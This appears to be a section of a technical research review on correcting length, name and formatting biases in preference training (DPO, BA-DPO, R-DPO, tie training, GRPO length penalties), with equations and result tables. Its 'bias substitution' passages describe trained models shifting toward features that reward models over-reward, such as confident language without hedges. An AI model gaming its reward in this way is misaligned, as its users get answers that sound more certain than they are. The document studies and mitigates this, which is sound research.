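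| Learning rate of θ relative to a | Final θ | Final a | Odds of the longer response, compared with the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | × 243 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.11 | × 3 |
| 99 | 1.09 | 0.01 | × 1.1 |

The split therefore depends on whether θ or the policy learns faster. Once θ has balanced the wins against the losses, the net gradient on the tilt is also zero, so training doesn't move what θ already explains into the policy.

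A language model doesn't have a single tilt with its own learning rate, but Ferrara and colleagues found the same dependence on learning speed. When they raised the policy's learning rate fourfold, θ for gender-coded names barely changed (0.68 and 0.67), but the model's probability of signing with a woman's name rose from 0.53 to 0.64. Those probabilities correspond to tilts of roughly 0.01 and 0.06. A difference of 0.05 in the preference logit would be very hard to notice in the votes, but dividing it by β makes it obvious in the signatures.

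The starting value of θ mattered less. On MultiPref, with length as the feature, θ ended at 0.84 when it started at 0.99, only slightly higher than when it started at zero, and the researchers could not tell the resulting policies apart. The small difference in θ is in the expected direction, since a θ that starts higher leaves less for the policy to learn.

Two other choices should matter a great deal, although the paper doesn't test them. The first is starting from a model that DPO has already tuned while keeping the old reference policy. The tilt then already explains the votes, so θ has almost nothing left to fit. The second is penalizing large values of θ, a routine practice in machine learning that Ferrara and colleagues left out. The votes fit equally well however the bias is divided between θ and the policy, so even a tiny penalty would determine the split, and with enough training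 it would move all of the bias back into the policy.

### Training on ties

Ties, which are pairs of responses that someone has declared equal in true quality, add information that votes lack. Moya and colleagues mix ties into ordinary preference data, pick each tie's winner at random and leave DPO's loss unchanged.

Random labels on ties can reduce a model's bias toward longer responses. Suppose that in a tie, the model gives the longer response an implicit reward 1.10 higher than the shorter one. If the random label agrees with the model, the pair gets a training weight of 0.25, and if it disagrees, 0.75. Each happens half the time, so on average the tie pushes the model toward the shorter response with a strength of 0.25. The push fades as the reward gap closes. It doesn't affect the weight the model puts on quality, because the two responses are equally good.

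In the equilibrium equation for log-linear policies, ties add nothing to μ, the winners' average lead, because a random winner has no lead on average. They add to Σ, the average products of the feature differences, but only in the spurious features. Moya and colleagues describe this as adding curvature along spurious directions. The loss rises more steeply as a spurious weight moves away from zero, while the push to move it stays the same.

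Take the earlier example with two features, where winners lead by 0.2 in quality and by m in length. Let f be the share of ties in the training data, and let the length differences in ties have the same variance as in ordinary pairs. The equation for quality doesn't change, and the solution for length becomes

length weight = (2/β) × (m − 0.1) / (0.75 + f/(1 − f)).

For m = 0.2, where the annotators value length as much as quality, this gives:

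| Share of ties | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27/β | 0.27/β |
| 30% | 0.32/β | 0.17/β |
| 50% | 0.34/β | 0.11/β |
| 90% | 0.39/β | 0.02/β |

Only the denominator has changed. If the votes are unbiased (m = 0.1), the length weight stays at zero. A negative weight also shrinks toward zero. A developer who uses ties doesn't need to know the size or direction of the bias, whereas an offset of the wrong size or sign does damage. Tied responses can also differ in many features at once, including some that nobody has thought of, while an offset requires someone to identify the feature first.

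However, ties on their own suppress the model's length preference without accounting for the annotators' preference, which still affects their votes in the ordinary pairs. Because length and quality are correlated, training then attributes to quality some of the wins that came from length. This raises the weight on quality from 0.27/β, the value these annotators' votes reflect, toward 0.40/β.

Moya and colleagues' theorem covers any number of features, under the same assumption of small logits. In its simplest form, the spurious differences have variance λ in ordinary pairs and σ² in ties, equal in every direction. The spurious weights then shrink to at most

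(1 − f)λ / ((1 − f)λ + fσ²)

of their former size. With 30% ties and five times the variance, that is 0.32. The result needs an extra condition, which excludes ties that strengthen the overall pull toward spurious features while adding curvature. With a single spurious feature, as in the table, the weight always shrinks.

The test on a language model used the earlier hotel task. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with added ties that made up 30% of the data. The two hotels in a tie were almost equally good. In high-contrast ties, one hotel, chosen at random, got the best values of all the spurious attributes, such as lobby size, and the other got the worst. In low-contrast ties, the spurious attributes followed the small difference in quality.

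| Training data | Accuracy with the correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

The models trained with ties saw more data, but this can't explain why those trained with high-contrast ties did almost 10 points better on the reversed test than those trained with low-contrast ones. In a separate series of runs, making 10% of the data ties gave about half the gain of making 50% ties.

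Surprisingly, the model with high-contrast ties does better when the correlation is reversed than when it is absent. A small leftover weight on the spurious attributes would explain this. On the reversed test, the attributes favor the worse option in proportion to the difference in quality, so a small weight rarely outweighs quality. When the attributes are random, a large difference in lobby size sometimes coincides with a tiny difference in quality and decides the comparison.

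### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties reduce a model's reliance on spurious features far more than others. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both responses the same implicit reward. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each tie should reduce this reliance in a log-linear model, as the product of two factors. The first is the size of the tie's training update, which grows with the gap in implicit reward between its two responses. The second is how well that update lines up with the model's current reliance, after the other weights have readjusted. This alignment can be negative, so some ties increase the reliance.

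Calculating the alignment requires the curvature of the training loss, which is expensive for a language model. The gap g is cheap because it needs only the probabilities of the two responses. If the feature differences in ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in ordinary pairs, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to

g × tanh(g/2).

A tie with a gap of 1.10 is then worth about 110 times as much as one with a gap of 0.1. The simple rule is to train an ordinary DPO model, rank the ties by absolute gap, and retrain with the highest-ranked ones.

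In log-linear simulations, 100 ties selected this way gave the same accuracy under reversed correlations as about 300 random ones. The researchers then tried Llama 3.2 1B on two tasks. In the hotel task, they made each tie by copying the winner's profile and replacing its spurious attributes with another hotel's. The other task paired a safe response with an unsafe one, and the safe one always won. They inserted emojis so that the safe response usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. They made ties for this task by deleting the emojis from a safe response. The table shows accuracy on the reversed tests with 500 ties.

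| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Both tasks guarantee the ties are real, since deleting emojis doesn't make a response less safe. With natural data the rule could backfire. A large gap means the model rates one response much higher, and sometimes that response will be better. If a pool contains false ties, ranking by the gap would tend to put those at the top. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

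### Ties and an offset together

Training on ties sets up a tug-of-war, in which ordinary pairs pull the model toward length and ties pull it back. A feature offset could end it. Suppose the loss adds θ to the logit of ordinary pairs, as in BA-DPO, but adds nothing to the logit of ties. In the case where the longer response wins 75% of the votes, the loss on ordinary pairs depends only on a + θ and is smallest when the sum is 1.10. The average loss on a tie depends only on a:

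−½ log σ(a) − ½ log σ(−a).

The loss on ties is smallest at a = 0. Setting a to 0 and θ to 1.10 minimizes both losses, and any other split raises the loss on ties. Ties would therefore determine c, which votes leave undetermined. In the two-feature example, the solution is a weight of 0.27/β on quality, zero weight on length and an offset of 0.27 per unit of length, whatever the share of ties. The weight on quality no longer drifts upward because the offset accounts for the preference for length in the votes.

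The ties have to be exempt from the offset. If it applied to them too, their loss would also depend only on a + θ. Fitting the ties and votes together would then give a compromise value for the sum but still not determine a and θ separately.

This is an inference from the formulas, and neither Ferrara and colleagues nor Moya and colleagues report training with both. In principle any number of ties would be enough, but in practice a handful might not be. A small tilt a raises the loss on a tie above its minimum by about a²/8. A tilt of 0.1 therefore adds only 0.00125 to the minimum loss of 0.69 per tie, yet it multiplies the odds of the longer response by 2.7. Learning rates would still matter in a short run.

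A tilt of 0 also preserves the reference policy's odds rather than making them even. If the reference policy writes the longer of two equally good answers nine times out of ten, the trained model will too. Ties give a reason to anchor to the reference policy, whereas BA-DPO relies on θ adapting fastest during training. To reach a stated target, the ties would need a fixed offset, like b in the experiment with names.

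### Pairs that differ only in the feature

Quality is most closely matched in counterfactual pairs, where the two responses are identical except for the feature. Ferrara and colleagues included 1,462 such pairs in their simulated dataset, each made by signing the same response with two different names. The version with the woman's name won with log-odds of 0.95, close to the true average bias of 1.00. Across all pairs that differed in the feature, the log-odds were 0.71, because differences in quality made the votes noisier.

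Votes on such pairs still measure only the sum of tilt and bias. If annotators pick the woman's name 72% of the time on otherwise identical letters, calling this bias requires assuming that the name doesn't affect a letter's quality. That assumption is easy to accept for names, and it allows training on the pairs as ties without collecting any votes.

Length has no such pairs, because making an answer longer means adding something to it, which may be a useful example, a repetition or a mistake. The human judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting study mildly disliked the exaggerated features. If the verbose versions were slightly worse than the originals, training on the two as ties would teach the model to favor length to offset the difference. Rare words are an intermediate case. Replacing "delve into" with "examine" barely changes the meaning, but "nuanced" has no exact plain synonym,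 so removing it may slightly change the sentence's meaning.

### Annotators with a known bias

Ferrara and colleagues also propose, as future work, collecting a small set of votes from annotators known to be unbiased. Ordinary votes already determine the differences between annotators' biases, so knowing that one annotator has zero bias would determine everyone else's. Unlike a declaration that two responses are equal, these votes could also show that a feature, such as a numbered list in a recipe, has some real value.

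The set might have to be large. When votes split about evenly, the standard error of the log-odds from n votes is about 2/√n, so 400 votes on counterfactual pairs estimate the tilt with a standard error of about 0.1. With β = 0.1, an error of that size multiplies the model's odds by 2.7 if training fits it fully. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 40,000 votes. Ordinary pairs would require even more votes, because they also vary in quality.

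It's also unclear how to tell whether an annotator is unbiased. The natural check requires pairs that are equally good but differ in the feature, to see whether the annotator's votes split evenly.

### Who decides that two responses are equal?

In the hotel experiments, a formula defined quality, so the researchers could find ties by calculation. For real answers, someone has to judge whether a 200-word answer and a 400-word answer are equally good, and length bias distorts that judgment.

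Annotators marked 26% of the judgments in MultiPref as ties, and Ferrara and colleagues dropped them. Using them for tie training would be a mistake if the annotators favor length. An annotator with a bias of 0.8 toward long answers calls two responses equal when the longer one is worse by 0.8. A model that learns to treat such pairs as equal has to give the longer response 0.8 of extra reward for its length, which restores the full bias.

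Moya and colleagues point out that ties needn't be exact, as long as the differences in quality are small compared with the differences in spurious features. But in their analysis of near-ties, the errors average to zero and are unrelated to the spurious features. If the longer response in each declared tie is really better by 0.05, the errors don't average out, and the model learns a bias of about 0.05 against length. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the longer response by 0.61.

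Using ties still has an advantage over picking α or c directly. Few people have an opinion on whether α should be 0.005 or 0.02, but two people can read the same pair of answers, disagree about whether they are equally good, and explain why. A developer can also spend more on each of a few hundred ties than on each of a million votes, for example by paying experts to check every claim in both answers. If the experts have a bias of 0.1 where ordinary annotators have one of 0.8, the model ends up with roughly the experts' bias, and no one could detect it from the training data.

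## How much of the length bias do the corrections remove?

BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of a bias that Ferrara and colleagues added to simulated votes, but only about half of the extra length that DPO learned from real annotators. In the same tests, R-DPO removed more of the extra length and probably overcorrected. Elsewhere, R-DPO barely shortened answers, even with a stronger penalty.

### A bias of known size

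Ferrara and colleagues took 7,177 response pairs from UltraFeedback and signed most of the responses with first names from published lists, which code each name as a woman's or a man's and as Black or white. Sixty simulated annotators then voted, four on each pair. GPT-4 had scored each response's quality from 1 to 10. An annotator's preference logit was half the difference between the two scores plus the annotator's own bias toward the names. The biases averaged about 1 each for women's names and Black-coded names, although one group of 20 annotators were biased against Black-coded names.

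The researchers trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5 0.5B. For Llama 3.1 8B they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. They repeated the main comparison on Mistral 7B as a check. Each run took 1,000 steps of 32 votes with β = 0.1, and results are averaged over three random seeds. On 300 new prompts, they measured how much probability the model gave to each group of names in the signature. The share removed is the part of DPO's shift away from the reference policy that a correction undoes, so DPO scores 0% and the reference policy 100%.

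| Model and names | Reference policy | DPO | BA-DPO | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, women's | 0.498 | 0.964 | 0.549 | 89% |
| Qwen 0.5B, Black-coded | 0.517 | 0.991 | 0.608 | 81% |
| Llama 8B, women's | 0.465 | 0.967 | 0.492 | 95% |
| Llama 8B, Black-coded | 0.521 | 0.986 | 0.555 | 93% |
| Mistral 7B, women's | 0.466 | 0.988 | 0.505 | 93% |
| Mistral 7B, Black-coded | 0.503 | 0.995 | 0.552 | 90% |

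These figures are for BA-DPO with one offset per attribute, the same for all annotators. Adding a personal deviation for each annotator improved the shares by at most two points.

Ferrara and colleagues attribute the weaker result for Black-coded names in the smallest model to disagreement among the annotators. Measuring the shift in probabilities probably matters more, because probabilities close to 1 have little room to move. In log-odds, BA-DPO undid about 94% of the shift for women's names and 92% for Black-coded names.

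The correction doesn't seem to have lowered the quality of the answers. After their signatures were removed, BA-DPO's answers scored about as well as DPO's on a separate reward model.

Methods for handling disagreement among annotators did much worse. Group-DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group of annotators the model currently fits worst, removed 4% to 8% of the shift for women's names and 11% to 18% for Black-coded names. All three groups favored women's names, and reweighting the groups can't do much about a bias they share.

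### Why the planted test is easier than a real one

The simulated votes follow exactly the formula that BA-DPO fits, so the experiment shows that training can recover a bias of this form, but not that real annotators have such biases. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge this and say their model could be wrong about the real votes.

Names are also convenient in other ways. The researchers assigned them at random, so they are unrelated to quality, and about a fifth of the pairs differ only in the name. A name appears in one place in the response, whereas length depends on whether the model stops or continues after each token. The smallest model's reference policy also used each group of names about equally often, so roughly equal use was an obvious value to return to.

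Even under these conditions, the offset has to adapt as fast as the policy. With LoRA on the 0.5B model, quadrupling the policy's learning rate barely moved θ but cut the share of the bias removed from 93% to 72% for women's names and from 84% to 55% for Black-coded names.

### Real annotators and the held-out gap

Two crowd workers and two experts judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons. Ferrara and colleagues dropped ties, which left 30,847 votes. They held out a tenth of the prompts and trained on the rest with the same models and settings as before. DPO made the answers 96 tokens longer than the reference policy's at 0.5B and 68 tokens longer at 8B.

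The number of tokens removed can't show whether a correction worked, because nobody knows how long the answers should be. Removing 100% of the increase would restore the reference policy's length, which may be too short if the trained model's answers contain more useful material. The percentage removed can also be well over 100% for a broken model, such as one that stops after a single sentence.

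The researchers also used votes from the held-out prompts to check how often the implicit reward was higher for the response that won. They did this separately for pairs in which one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and for pairs closer in length. The held-out gap, as this report calls it, is the accuracy on the first kind of pair minus the accuracy on the second. The longer response won 73% of the time on the first kind of pair, so a model that always picked it there and guessed on all other pairs would have a gap of 0.23.

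| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Share removed | Gap | Tokens, 8B | Share removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | | | 310 | | |
| DPO | 385 | 0% | 0.126 | 378 | 0% | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, one offset | 341 | 45% | 0.019 | 344 | 50% | 0.034 |
| BA-DPO, with personal deviations | 335 | 51% | 0.001 | 347 | 46% | 0.046 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | 77% | −0.040 | 317 | 89% | −0.038 |
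| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 0.088 | 383 | −7% | 0.061 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | −6% | 0.122 | 381 | −5% | 0.097 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the added length at both sizes, while moving as far from the reference policy as DPO did in KL divergence per token. Its gap looks better at 0.5B than at 8B, but the 95% intervals are as wide as ±0.045, so the difference may be noise. Results on Mistral 7B were similar. With one shared offset, BA-DPO removed 48% (±29 points) of an 82-token increase, and the gap fell from 0.107 to 0.049.

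The slower version of BA-DPO, with a free offset for each annotator and no shared mean, removed only 17% of the added length at 0.5B parameters. It removed 16% when the votes were assigned to annotators at random, so the annotators' identities contributed little or nothing to the debiasing in that version.

Part of the reason BA-DPO removes only half of the length bias is probably that it adds no offset to pairs below its length-ratio threshold of 1.5. The win rates that Ferrara and colleagues give for different thresholds imply that the longer response also wins about 65% of the votes when it is between 1.25 and 1.5 times as long. On those pairs, the policy learns to prefer longer responses just as it would under DPO.

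In the smaller model, the offset was also about 0.19 below the longer response's log-odds of winning. If the policy made up the difference, it would raise the odds of the longer response almost sevenfold, though some of that may be because some longer answers were better.

### Is zero the right target for the gap?

A model that had learned nothing would also have a gap of zero, so a zero gap alone is limited reassurance. The underlying accuracies show how close the smaller models are to having learned nothing. These accuracies come from an earlier set of runs with slightly different numbers, and each of the two R-DPO rows comes from a single run.

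| Model at 0.5B | Accuracy, similar lengths | Accuracy, clearly different lengths |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.1% | 64.0% |
| BA-DPO, one offset | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 51.7% | 46.9% |
| R-DPO, α = 0.02 | 46.7% | 28.7% |

When length doesn't help predict the votes, none of these models does much better than chance. BA-DPO has clearly stopped relying on length, but these results provide little evidence that it has learned to detect quality instead.

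Zero may not even be the right value for an unbiased model. Biased votes are harder to predict for a model that doesn't share the bias, which pushes its gap below zero. Longer and shorter responses may also differ more in quality than responses of similar length, which would push the gap up. The planted data allow a rough check on this. When Ferrara and colleagues used target anchoring to bring a DPO model's names back to an even split, its gap was about −0.05. A BA-DPO model that still slightly favored women's and Black-coded names had a gap of 0.005, which looks better but isn't. (The planted data exaggerate the effect somewhat, since an unbiased model can only guess on pairs that differ in nothing but the name.)

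R-DPO's gap of −0.04 doesn't by itself establish that the bias has reversed and the model now prefers shorter responses, although Ferrara and colleagues read it that way. The 46.9% accuracy is better evidence, because a model that ignored length and guessed would get 50%. The bias is clearly reversed at α = 0.02, where the model scored 28.7% and a rule that always picked the shorter response would score about 27%. That model's answers averaged 138 tokens, and the judge rated them below the reference policy's.

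The two measures give different results for SamPO. Its gap was smaller than DPO's at both sizes, so it relied less on length for fixed pairs. But the answers it generated were longer than DPO's at 0.5B, and the difference at 8B was within the margin of error. Park and colleagues had seen the same kind of mismatch with R-DPO.

A gap can also open when the answers themselves show hardly any bias. Ferrara and colleagues also ran BA-DPO with Markdown formatting as the named feature. At 0.5B, DPO raised the rate of formatted answers by 0.035, less than the ±0.053 margin of error, but it opened a gap of 0.066. BA-DPO reduced the gap to 0.004.

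### R-DPO in other studies

Park and colleagues introduced R-DPO in 2024 and tested it mainly on Pythia 2.8B. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, DPO's answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, while R-DPO with α = 0.1 showed little or no early increase. After two passes, R-DPO's answers were almost half as long as DPO's, and GPT-4 chose them more often, even though it tends to favor longer answers.

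Raising β also shortens answers, so Park and colleagues compared R-DPO at a low β with plain DPO at β = 0.5, choosing runs whose answers had the same average length. R-DPO's win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and close to 15% higher on the Reddit summaries. Strengthening the KL penalty therefore didn't reproduce the full benefit of the length penalty.

Later results are less encouraging. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applied R-DPO to online training, where the model writes both responses in every new pair and a reward model picks the winner. Training started from a Mistral 7B model and ran for four rounds of 5,000 prompts each. Answers reached an average of 1,613 characters with R-DPO, compared with 1,709 without a correction.

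The table puts the results on one scale by giving the share of the length bias removed, with the model's length before any preference training as the baseline. Lengths are in tokens, except in the last row, where they are in characters.

| Model and data | α | Before | DPO | R-DPO | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, MultiPref | 0.005 | 289 | 385 | 311 | 77% |
| Llama 8B, MultiPref | 0.005 | 310 | 378 | 317 | 89% |
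| Qwen 0.5B, MultiPref (earlier runs) | 0.02 | 295 | 385 | 138 | 273% |
| Phi-2 2.7B, UltraFeedback | 0.05 | 252 | 276 | 269 | 29% |
| Mistral 7B, online | 0.01 | 901 | 1,709 | 1,613 | 12% |

The Phi-2 row, from an appendix by Park and colleagues, is hard to reconcile with the row above it. A penalty of 0.02 wrecked the model in that row, while a penalty of 0.05 shortened Phi-2's answers by seven tokens, with the same β and nominally the same learning rate. Phi-2 was trained for about 500 steps, half as many as the Qwen runs, and DPO itself lengthened its answers by only 9%, compared with 33% for Qwen. The shorter training can't be the whole explanation. When the longer of two responses wins by 100 tokens, α = 0.05 adds 5 to the logit, so the pair starts with a weight below 0.01. Nearly all the training should therefore have come from pairs in which the shorter response won.

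A weak penalty doesn't explain the online result either. Kim and colleagues used β = 0.01 in these runs, so a fully trained model would have made a response 63% less likely for each additional token, compared with 5% in the MultiPref runs at α = 0.005. The actual model's reduction was far smaller than 63%.

A more likely reason is that two samples from the same model tend to be similar in length, so a length offset has little effect. Kim and colleagues don't report the length differences, so this is a guess. New votes in every round can also restore a preference for length that the previous round weakened.

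Their first-round results are also odd, because answers were longer with the stronger penalty than with no correction. The average was 1,418 characters without a correction, 1,385 with α = 0.01, and 1,519 with α = 0.1. They don't report repeated R-DPO runs, so some of this could be noise. The loss they print also has the length term outside the logistic function, where it would have no effect on training. That is probably a misprint, since the formula also lacks its logarithm, but it is a reason to be cautious about this result.

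For comparison, the paper's own method reduced the average length to 1,187 characters. It describes the wanted features, such as clarity or depth, in the system prompt and keeps their mix constant from round to round, rather than applying a scalar correction.

### Length normalization and LMPO

Dividing the score by length does not reliably shorten answers. Li and colleagues compared DPO, SimPO and their own LMPO from four starting points. These are the average lengths on AlpacaEval 2, with the strength λ of LMPO's variable margin in the last column:

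| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | LMPO | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 1,082 | 1,477 | 1,803 | 1,351 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,350 | 1,881 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 914 | 1,585 | 1,818 | 1,601 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,788 | 1,791 | 0.2 |

SimPO produced longer answers than DPO in three of the four cases. SimPO also adds a target margin and drops the reference policy, which can lengthen answers by itself, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length normalization. The DPO figures come from the original SimPO experiments, but Li and colleagues trained the Mistral versions of SimPO themselves, and their results often differed from the published ones.

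LMPO's answers were shorter than SimPO's in three cases, but the comparison with DPO is less favorable. LMPO's answers were at most about 9% shorter than DPO's, in the one setting with λ = 1.0. When Li and colleagues lowered λ to 0.2 in that setting, the average length rose to 1,726, well above DPO's 1,477. The raw win rate stayed at about 15% throughout, so in this case the higher λ shortened answers without visibly reducing the win rate.

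On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder user queries, LMPO gave the shortest answers of the three methods with three of the starting models. It gave the longest with Llama 3 8B Base, averaging 1,114 tokens against 563 for DPO. Li and colleagues suspect the tokenizer, which sometimes inserts an extra marker at the start of a text. A few extra markers can't account for 550 tokens, though they may have changed what the model wrote. Their ablation also suggests a cause in the loss itself. Removing the standardization of the margin lowered the average to 630 tokens. Removing LMPO's length adjustment lowered it to 843, so at least in this setting, the part of the loss that should control length made the answers longer.

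Some of the disagreement between studies comes only from the units they use. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which also changes how the loss scores a response, reports 10% to 40% shorter output and better performance. R-DPO's reductions of 77% and 89% on MultiPref are instead shares of the length that DPO added. As shares of the whole answer, they were 19% and 16%, and BA-DPO's were about 10%. Cutting DPO's answers in the MultiPref runs by 40% would have made them far shorter than they were before preference training.

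## Does the pressure move to another feature?

A correction can shorten a model's answers without improving them, because the model may start relying on another feature that happens to earn high ratings from annotators or reward models. This shift of optimization pressure from a corrected spurious feature to another one is called bias substitution. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that we should expect it because spurious features correlate with each other and each carries some information about quality. It could happen in two ways, and a feature offset is exposed mainly to the first.

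### Correlations in the reference policy

Take two features of an answer, its length and how confident it sounds, and measure both in standard deviations under the reference policy. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the reward is 0.1 per unit of length plus 0.05 per unit of confidence. Under the usual objective, the best policy then has these averages:

length = (0.1 + 0.05ρ)/β, confidence = (0.05 + 0.1ρ)/β.

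Removing the reward for length takes 0.1 out of both formulas, so average confidence changes by −0.1ρ/β. With β = 0.1:

| Correlation ρ | Length before and after | Confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 and 0.25 | 1 and 0.5 |

The reward for confidence is the same throughout. In the top row, long answers hedge more, so the reward for length had been holding confidence down, and removing it lets confidence rise. In the bottom row, the same correction reduces both biases. Whether the confidence bias gets worse therefore depends on the sign of the correlation between length and confidence, and pressure taken off length doesn't always move to another feature in this model, contrary to the common view.

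### Votes that nothing explains

The pressure can also move to another feature through the votes. Suppose annotators like long answers and don't care about lists, but the two features have a correlation of 0.5 across pairs. If winning answers lead by 0.2 in length, they also lead by 0.1 in lists. The equilibrium equation for log-linear policies gives a weight of 0.4/β on length and 0 on lists.

If we force the length weight to zero and leave the votes unchanged, the best remaining fit puts a weight of 0.2/β on lists, because lists are now the best predictor of long answers' wins. The model learns a preference for lists that no annotator has. Ties between answers that differ only in length would push the model in this direction.

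A feature offset avoids the problem. Adding c times the length difference to the preference logit changes the length weight to (0.4 − c)/β and leaves the weight on lists at 0 for any c. The offset accounts for the long answers' wins, so no other feature has to. This assumes the model can represent length itself and that training runs until the weights settle.

*Reward Bias Substitution* cites a similar effect in image classifiers, where suppressing a known shortcut made them rely more on another, unlabelled shortcut.

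### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

The paper's main experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. A frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted a length penalty:

score = reward − λ × tokens/100.

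They trained models on UltraFeedback prompts for 600 steps, with λ at 0, 4 and 8 and four random seeds for each value. The models then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia question, the models wrote an answer and stated the probability that it was right. In a separate test, a user questioned the model's answer to see whether the model would abandon it.

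| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answers abandoned under pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

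AUROC is the chance that a right answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, and calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. At λ = 8, the changes in length, TriviaQA accuracy, stated confidence and both calibration measures were significant. Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage.

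There is good reason to suspect that the pressure moves to confidence. *One Bias After Another* tested this reward model and four others by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. Leaving out a hedge also saves tokens, so a length penalty adds to the reward for leaving it out.

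Still, the numbers only partly fit this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. It isn't obvious why a pull toward confident language would make a model worse at trivia. The researchers didn't test whether the reward depended more on confidence after the correction. They also didn't count refusals, and any refusals would probably have lowered the accuracy figure. Results also seem to have varied a lot between seeds, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

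There was also hardly any length bias to correct. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens, perhaps because answers were capped at 256 tokens. A λ of 4 brought the average length back to about that of the original model, with no clear loss of accuracy. Accuracy clearly fell at λ = 8, where answers were 22 tokens shorter than the original model's. A weaker reading of the experiment is that pushing answers well below their natural length reduces accuracy and is accompanied by some extra confidence.

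### How far this carries over to DPO

The GRPO penalty acts on an explicit reward, while an offset in DPO acts on the preference logits of fixed pairs. An appendix to the paper connects the two by showing that, if both DPO and R-DPO reach their ideal optimum, R-DPO's policy is the one that would result from subtracting α per token from DPO's implicit reward. This is the same kind of penalty as in GRPO, with λ = 8 corresponding to an α of 0.08. The rest of the implicit reward doesn't change, so other features can change only through their correlation with length in the reference policy.

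The two methods differ in real runs, which stop short of the optimum. GRPO samples new answers from the model, so it can find and reinforce short, confident ones that score well. An offset only reweights existing pairs. When the offset is strong, as with α = 0.02, the model learns mostly from pairs in which the shorter response was preferred, and it also picks up whatever else those preferred responses have in common.

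The penalty strengths aren't comparable either. Relative to β, the penalty at λ = 8 was nominally 20 times as strong as R-DPO's at α = 0.02 and β = 0.1, yet it shortened answers by only 17%. So the experiment makes side effects from a length offset plausible but gives little evidence of their size.

### Markdown after a length offset

The most direct evidence on offsets comes from Ferrara and colleagues, who checked how often their length-corrected models used Markdown formatting. MultiPref's annotators favored formatted answers about as strongly as long ones, with log-odds of 0.98 and 0.99. These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model:

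| Model | Tokens | Markdown rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | 0.583 |
| DPO | 385 | 0.618 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.636 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | 0.634 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.02 | 138 | 0.70 |

Ferrara and colleagues conclude from the last row that the pressure on length had moved to Markdown. It may have, but the row comes from a single run of a model that had largely broken down. They also adjust the Markdown rate to the reference policy's distribution of lengths, so that a model can't lower its rate just by writing less. Because a model averaging 138 tokens writes few long answers, those few probably weigh heavily in the adjusted rate.

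At α = 0.005, where the model still worked, the results show no clear sign that the pressure moved to another feature. The rate of 0.634 is well within DPO's margin of error of ±0.053, and at 8 billion parameters the two rates were 0.568 and 0.567.

With the smaller model, the held-out gap for formatting fell instead of rising, from 0.066 under DPO to −0.039 under R-DPO at α = 0.005. The pattern was almost the same at 8 billion parameters. On fixed pairs, the length offset therefore seems to have removed the learned preference for formatting as well, probably because formatted answers in MultiPref tend to be longer (bottom row of the first table). However, the answers these models wrote had no less Markdown, so fixed pairs and generated answers give different results here too.

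### A bias that nobody declared

A policy can also stay biased on a feature without any pressure moving to that feature. In the experiment with signed responses, Ferrara and colleagues also gave BA-DPO an offset for only one of the two attributes, gender or race, and the policy kept its bias on the other. They treat this as the same pattern as the Markdown result, but it is better described as persistence, because DPO had already pushed both biases close to their maximum and left little room for an increase.

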